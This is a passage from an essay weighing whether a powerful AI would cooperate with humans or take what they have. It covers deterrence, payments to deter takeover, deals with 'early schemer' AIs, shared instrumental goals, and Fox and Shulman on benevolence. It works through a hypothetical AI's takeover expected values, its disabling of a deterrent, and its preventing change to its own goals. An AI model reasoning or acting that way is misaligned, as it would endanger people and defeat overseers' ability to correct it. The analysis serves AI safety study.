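Comparative advantage shows that trading with someone can be better than ignoring them, but it doesn't show that trading is better than taking what they have. The lawyer can't take over the accountant's office and rent it out. Suppose a technician saves the calculator 10 units of computing power a day, but lives on land and electricity that could provide 15. If removing her took no resources, the calculator would gain 5 units a day. Her work protects her only if it is worth more than what she uses, or if removing her would take more resources than it would free.

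Salib and Goldstein think that an AI would have to be very powerful before it could ignore what it would lose in a conflict, partly because people facing defeat could destroy the things it wants. They mention a possible automatic system that would do this after a successful takeover. In the repeated game, such a threat would lower the stronger party's payoff after a breakdown, perhaps from 4 back to 1 or 2. But the system would protect people only if the AI couldn't disable it first, and it would endanger everyone if it went off by mistake.

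Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights, including those to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and full privacy. A system that improves or multiplies quickly has less to lose if cooperation breaks down, and one with full privacy is harder to monitor. These exclusions make sense within the game, but they would be hard to enforce against an already powerful system. They concede that cooperation is impossible at the limit of AI power.

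### Paying for peace

Shulman had suggested another kind of bargain in 2010. People could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a threatening system would get from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression. Suppose the pi calculator would get a trillion digits from cooperation and 100 trillion from a successful takeover. If a takeover attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, its expected value would be 2 trillion digits, so the calculator's owner could make cooperation more attractive by offering enough extra computing power to calculate just over a trillion more digits. At a 60 per cent chance, the offer would have to cover just over 59 trillion more.

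A weak system will therefore accept less in a bargain than a strong one. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed that developers offer deals to AI systems that have goals of their own but can't yet take over, for example in return for revealing those goals. But like Hume's creatures, such a system could do nothing if the developers promised it computing power later and broke the promise. If they provided the computing power in advance, they would be strengthening an agent they had reason to fear. Courts that enforced the promise would help. Developers would also have a reason to keep it if they wanted to make similar deals with later systems, which would take into account how they had treated earlier ones.

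### Chefs who share a kitchen

All these proposals try to give agents an outside reason for restraint. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for a reason in the nature of instrumental goals. Someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake won't mind if the oven melts afterward. But while he is out getting cocoa powder, he does care what happens to the oven, eggs and milk. He wants the cocoa only for the cake, so he has reason not to get it in a way that spoils the rest of the plan.

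Wentworth and Lorell imagine a chef who cares only about the long-term success of his restaurant. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow or exactly what the other chefs will need. But nearly any dish requires clean plates, counter space and money, so he tries to keep these available to everyone, and he puts the eggs back where his colleagues will find them. This chef has a reason to share because everyone needs the same things, whereas pessimists expect agents with the same needs to compete for them.

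The chefs all want the restaurant to succeed, however, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that such a chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. Suppose that two chefs use the same counter, but one cares only about cakes and the other only about soup. Wiping the counter would take the cake chef five minutes and save the soup chef ten. If they shared a final goal, this would be time well spent. Without one, the cake chef has reason to wipe the counter only if he will need it himself, or if the soup chef is likely to return the favour or retaliate. The second reason depends on what the soup chef can do, as in the repeated game.

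Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the idea by building an AI with no separate final goal. It would avoid interfering with the things that most agents need, such as the plates and counter space, and so would rarely get in anyone's way. One commenter predicted that such a system would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and asked whether other people could spend its money. Someone defending the idea replied that the system would build these things only where this didn't obstruct other plans, and would make them easy for others to use.

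Another commenter compared the limits to prices. A single planner with many robots could charge each task for the iron and robot-hours it used, so that no task wasted what another needed. A defender of the post used this idea to suggest that planners with different final goals might arrive at similar divisions of property. But how much a planner values an hour of robot time depends on its goal. Prices between the calculator and the chess player would also depend on what each owned at the start. Economists call a division efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. By that definition, the calculator owning all the computers would be efficient, since the chess player could gain only at the calculator's expense.

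The limits also don't specify whose needs count. A commenter described a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The others thought they were disturbing nobody, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons. Another commenter pointed out that rules that keep a kitchen convenient for chefs do little to help the cockroaches. Telling a colleague where the eggs are is helpful, but the same openness can be dangerous with hostile agents, such as a thief.

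Wentworth and Lorell's idea is more promising as a guide for engineers who already want a system to leave people room for their own plans. The engineers couldn't list everyone's goals, but they could teach the system not to cut off power, destroy working equipment or use up money that others rely on. Hart's minimum rules also protect things that people need whatever else they want. Convergence can therefore help define common limits even where it gives a powerful agent no reason to follow them.

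### Cooperation without benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat people better. It might see that doing so served its goals, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They thought each was insufficient or unlikely unless people designed the system for it.

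The first is the kind of cooperation that the repeated game describes. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, an account of a talk by Fox, Cannon (2010) reports that such benevolence depends on others' capacity to monitor, punish and reward. In the game, monitoring raises the chance of detecting a raid, punishment lowers the payoff after a breakdown, and rewards raise the payoff from cooperation. Fox doubted that people could do these things to a superintelligent system.

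A lasting disposition would remove the need for constant supervision, as Gauthier hoped. But an agent that adopted it as a means would have reason to keep it only while it was useful or too difficult to remove. Humans sometimes do better, as when two business partners who began cooperating for profit become friends and then help each other even when they have nothing to gain. An agent that protects its final goals would have reason to prevent such a change in itself.

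An agent that valued human welfare for its own sake would have a reason to spare people even when they could neither reward nor punish it. Hume similarly expected humanity to restrain us in our treatment of the defenceless creatures he imagined. But he assumed that people already have some humanity, whereas someone would have to build a similar concern for people into a machine.
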